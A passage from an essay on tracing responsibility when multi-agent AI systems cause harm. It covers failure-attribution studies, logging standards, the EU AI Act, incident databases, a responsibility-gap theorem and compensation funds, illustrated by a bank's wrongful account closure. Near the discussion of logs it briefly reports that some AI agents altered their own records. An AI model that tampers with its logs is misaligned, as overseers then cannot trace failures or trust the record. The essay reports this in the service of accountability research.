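The accuracy figures also depend on the rule for assigning blame. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) sometimes blame a later error instead of the earliest decisive one. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent assigned to check facts misses it, they blame the checker, because the task could still have succeeded until the checker missed it.

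Suppose the bank added a fourth model to compare each summary with the actual deposits, and that model missed the mistake about the painter. The decisive error would be the summary under the rule that Zhang and colleagues use, but the failed check under the rule that Chen and colleagues use. The second rule resembles the doctrine of last clear chance and has the same weakness if the checker could not have seen the problem. Neither rule is wrong, but a company that reports "the root cause" without stating its rule omits a choice that could decide which supplier gets the blame.

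*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds a third candidate, the first point where a run went off course in a way that led to the failure. The study classed that point as a decision in only 40 of 95 failed runs. An investigator looking for a bad decision in the other 55 would have started in the wrong place.

Experts often disagree about the faulty step too. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked three experts to mark every step that had contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some disagreements came from different ideas about how to do the task. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept one that started by writing code. The paper concludes that a failure often has no single root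 cause, and that earlier tests counted reasonable answers as wrong.

However, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports much closer agreement when three annotators labelled the critical error in each run. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.91 on customer-service style tasks averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on coding tasks averaging 120 steps. People may therefore agree fairly well on the critical error while disagreeing about the other errors. An investigator who needs the whole decision chain has a harder task than one who needs only the critical error.

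### From the faulty step to a person

A perfect attribution tool would point the bank to the first model's summary. A machine wrote that summary, so the bank would still have to look for the accountable person.

The tool can select only from the steps in the log, which begins when the painter's transactions reach the first model in June. The log omits the analyst's test in March, the permission in April, and the decision to give the third model a score without the deposits it was based on.

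The two searches also rely on different counterfactuals. Failure attribution tests what would have happened if the model had written a correct summary, while an investigator considers what would have happened if a person had done something within their authority, such as requiring a phone call before a closure. That call would probably have saved the painter's account even with the wrong summary. So the person who could most easily have prevented the harm may have had nothing to do with the step that caused it.

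Knowing which step was faulty still helps the bank work out whom to question. If the summary was wrong, the bank can ask who tested the summaries, who received complaints about them and whether the supplier had warned of the problem. A pattern across many failures is better evidence than one case. The three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried were poor at explaining individual failures, but all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in one widely used system. If the bank's records showed that the first model had caused forty wrongful closures since April, anyone who received that figure and left the model running would find it hard to claim they didn't know about the problem.

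People can also examine the system before it runs. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares what an auditor can ask before, during and after a run. Before a run, the auditor has only the system's configuration and can ask whether the system has permissions it does not need. The head of fraud operations faced much the same question in April. Automated tools are not yet much help in answering it. On a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, the best AI judge reached about 0.70, while flagging every permission scored 0.60.

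Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, is more optimistic about finding the people responsible. He argues that the chain of human intention behind an AI system never breaks. People chose what the model should optimise, selected its training data, deployed it and typed the prompt, and somebody had a duty to watch for harm afterwards. He would trace these choices and divide liability according to how specific each person's intention was and how far they could have foreseen the harm.

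This is a good answer to the claim that the machine acted alone, but a person can make a deliberate choice without having the power to refuse a particular harm. The engineers who trained the first model to predict text could not have known that a bank would use it to close accounts. The head of fraud operations knew about the fault and permitted the closures, so she would rank far above them on Hilbert's criteria. Hilbert also accepts that existing law leaves gaps, including how to divide responsibility among many people and how to prove fault inside a model that nobody can interpret.

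### Missing records

All of this assumes that somebody kept the evidence. Chen and colleagues measured how much that evidence matters, using 220 failures with complete records. Their method found the right step 30% of the time when given each agent's inputs and the system's setup, but only 17% when given outputs alone. Accuracy in naming the agent fell less, from 66% to 54%. When they could also rerun the system from a suspicious step, they found the right step 33% of the time.

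The usual logs can be enough to detect a failure but almost useless for finding its cause. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) planted faults in 216 simulated runs and gave the records to five language models. In each faulty run, one component chose the wrong customer order, document or support ticket, and the system acted on that choice several steps later. With full records, the models found the origin in 34% to 97% of cases. Zhu and Pu then cut the records down to the general fields of OpenTelemetry and OpenInference, two common logging standards. The models still detected almost every failure, but none found the origin in more than 0.5% of cases.

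Much of the loss in accuracy came from leaving out what each component had decided. Removing only that information reduced every model's accuracy at finding the origin of the failure to zero. A company could avoid this problem by recording more than these general fields, but somebody would have to think of it before the failure.

Zhu and Pu also created pairs of failures with different origins but identical visible records, so nobody could have told them apart. Two of the five models named a single origin every time, even when instructed to check whether the evidence was sufficient. An organisation that relied on such a tool could blame one of its teams based on a guess. A low score is also ambiguous because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a sparse record and a weak method can produce the same number.

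Outside a laboratory, different companies often hold different parts of the record. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 analysis by Piernot and Ana Jankov for the privacy association IAPP, warns that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies commonly log what they send to an AI service and what they get back, but often not the model's version, the full prompt, the retrieved documents, or the thresholds and later processing that shaped the result. The supplier may also replace the model without the customer doing anything, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

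At the painter's bank, this could change who had the power to refuse. The analyst's test in March is good evidence of what the head of fraud operations knew in April, provided the model stayed the same. If the supplier replaced the first model in May, the report described a system that no longer existed by June. The investigator would want to know whether anyone at the supplier had announced the change, and whether anyone at the bank could have delayed it until the analyst repeated the test. Without version records, the bank might not know the model had changed.

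The EU's AI Act deals with part of this problem. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. These duties start on the same postponed dates as the rules on human oversight and, like those rules, would probably not help the painter.

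Six months is short compared with the time it takes to contest a decision. Nick van Terheyden won his dispute with Cigna seven months after his blood test, by which time a company keeping logs for only the minimum period could have deleted them. The phrase "under their control" also limits the requirement, because a bank that rents a model over the internet may control only its own half of the exchange. For most systems, the act does not specify which details a log must contain, but logs for remote identification systems must include who verified each result, which is the detail an investigator most needs.

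Longer and fuller logs would contain the painter's transactions, and a thief who stole the logs would learn a great deal about the bank's customers. Suppliers may also regard the prompts and settings recorded there as trade secrets. As a compromise, each company could keep its own part of the log under a shared case number and release it only to a court or regulator.

Logs also have to be out of the agents' reach, since METR found that some agents had altered parts of their own records.

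### What happens after an incident becomes public

When companies do not release their records, the public depends largely on journalists for information. Several public databases collect news reports of harm involving AI, and researchers have used them to study whether companies answer for that harm.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) draws on 9,001 incidents from three of these databases. AI models read the reports and identified each system's provider and deployer, using the AI Act's definitions. When a second model repeated the work on a sample, the two agreed more consistently on the provider (0.86 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on the deployer (0.66 to 0.84). News reports often name a well-known product, but it can be less clear which organisation used it. The databases also define the roles differently. One lists Meta as a deployer of its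 own AI, along with hackers who exploited it.

Allmendinger and colleagues could compare 1,901 incidents with what the company involved had told American investors before and after. In half of them, the company did not disclose that type of risk at either time. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed or came under attack, but for only 2% of those that damaged society more broadly, for example by harming the news media. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

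These figures cover only companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which are among the easiest to identify. The law requires them to disclose what matters to investors, so leaving something out doesn't necessarily break it. A bank might reasonably decide that one painter's account doesn't affect its share price, but the painter then cannot rely on financial reports to find out who knew about the fault.

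Identifying the company often does not produce an answer either. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, one of the largest collections of such incidents. Only 48 (5%) had a report that the database's editors had tagged as a response, and even a public acknowledgement can count as one. The editors began tagging responses in 2023 and rely on public sources, so they will have missed some.

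Richards and colleagues expected identifiable parties to be held to account more often, but found no such pattern. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system drew little or no formal response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of which involved deepfakes, led to the strongest demands for new laws. They also found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI got more substantial responses, such as a formal investigation, than individual users did.

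### When a procedure leaves nobody responsible

Even with complete records and cooperative companies, an investigator might not be able to find one responsible person. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that some decision procedures can produce outcomes for which no single person is responsible, however much anyone knows about the procedure.

Under this strict definition, a person is individually responsible for a result if, at some point, they could have guaranteed a different one, whatever anybody else did afterwards. The theorem assumes perfect information, meaning that people act in turn and can see every earlier choice. Every possible result then has an individually responsible person if and only if, however events unfold, the procedure at some point gives one person the power to settle the matter alone.

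Anyone who can settle a question either way is responsible for the result they choose, because they could have guaranteed the other. The theorem also shows, more surprisingly, that no other kind of procedure always leaves someone responsible.

The bank's committee of three decides by majority whether to let the agent close accounts. Suppose its members vote aloud in turn, and all three vote yes.

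- The first member could not have guaranteed a refusal, because the other two could have outvoted her.
- The second could have voted no, but that would have left the decision to the third.
- By the third member's turn there were already two votes in favour, so his vote made no difference.

Nobody is individually responsible for the 3–0 result. If the first two members had disagreed, the third would have had the deciding vote and would be responsible for whatever followed. The committee could make one member individually responsible for the permission by electing that member to decide alone, but the bank would lose the benefit of three independent judgements.

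Each committee member is still a cause of the permission under the NESS test, so the theorem is no excuse for the committee. But no member could have stopped the agent alone.

The theorem's condition is also stricter than an investigator usually needs, because it requires a responsible person for every result, including harmless ones. If the only danger is a wrongful approval, a veto is enough, because anyone who holds one could have prevented it. But a refusal can also do harm, as it may have done before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. If two managers must both agree before a company calls the police, and both refuse, neither could have guaranteed the call, because the other could still have blocked it. So neither is individually responsible for the failure to call. A company that wants somebody to answer for both kinds of mistake has to give one person the final decision.

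The final decision in an automated chain may belong to a model. If the bank let its third model close accounts without a reviewer, the procedure could satisfy the theorem because the model would have the power to settle each case. But the painter would still have no person to question about his account, and would have to go back to whoever gave the model that power.

### Compensation without a culprit

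A victim may need help long before anyone settles these questions. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm. For the painter, recourse would stop the harm by giving him access to his money, and repair would correct the bank's record of him. Reparation would cover his missed rent, and prevention would stop the same thing happening to someone else. The bank could do the first three without knowing which model made the mistake or who approved it, but prevention is much harder without that knowledge.

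Hilbert suggests borrowing from how the law handles vaccines, pollution and finance. Since 1988 the United States has paid people injured by certain vaccines from a fund financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Claimants do not have to show that anyone was at fault. If their injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time, they also do not have to prove that the vaccine caused it.

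A similar fund for AI could pay victims even if the harm was traced to a model that no longer existed. Its main drawback is that it weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose ten banks contribute equally to a fund that pays out £10 million a year for wrongful closures, and each bank causes £1 million of it. If one bank spent £200,000 on better checks and halved the harm it caused, the fund would save £500,000. But the bank's own contribution would fall by only £50,000, so it would have no financial reason to pay for the checks.

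The fund could charge more to banks that cause more harm, as insurers do. It would then have to trace each harm to a bank, though not to a person inside it. It would also have to define harm. A list of injuries works for vaccines because doctors can describe the injuries in advance, but AI systems can cause harms that nobody has listed.

Another approach is to presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence it was ordered to produce. It can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows a defect is likely.

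This gives companies a good reason to keep logs, because without them they will struggle to rebut the presumption. But a careful company could lose because its supplier kept poor records. The risk would be greatest for small firms, which have little power to demand logs from a large model provider. Companies may raise prices to cover the risk, or withdraw useful products. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, so the painter could not use it to recover his rent.

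American law on toxic waste shifts the burden of tracing onto the companies. If several of them polluted a site and nobody can separate their contributions, the government can make any one of them pay for the whole clean-up. That company can then sue the others for their shares. Under a similar rule for AI, the painter could recover everything from the bank, and the bank could pursue its suppliers. The companies have the logs, the contracts and the lawyers, so they are better placed than he is to find out what happened. But the company with the most money may pay for others' mistakes, and the lawsuits between companies can be expensive.

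All three approaches could let the people who approved the system avoid questions. Once the painter has his money, he has less reason to pursue the head of fraud operations, and the bank may prefer to treat the payment as a running cost. A fund could counter this by paying him at once, without waiting for an investigation. It could then charge the bank more if the bank could not produce its logs and show who had approved the agent, which would give the bank a reason to investigate.
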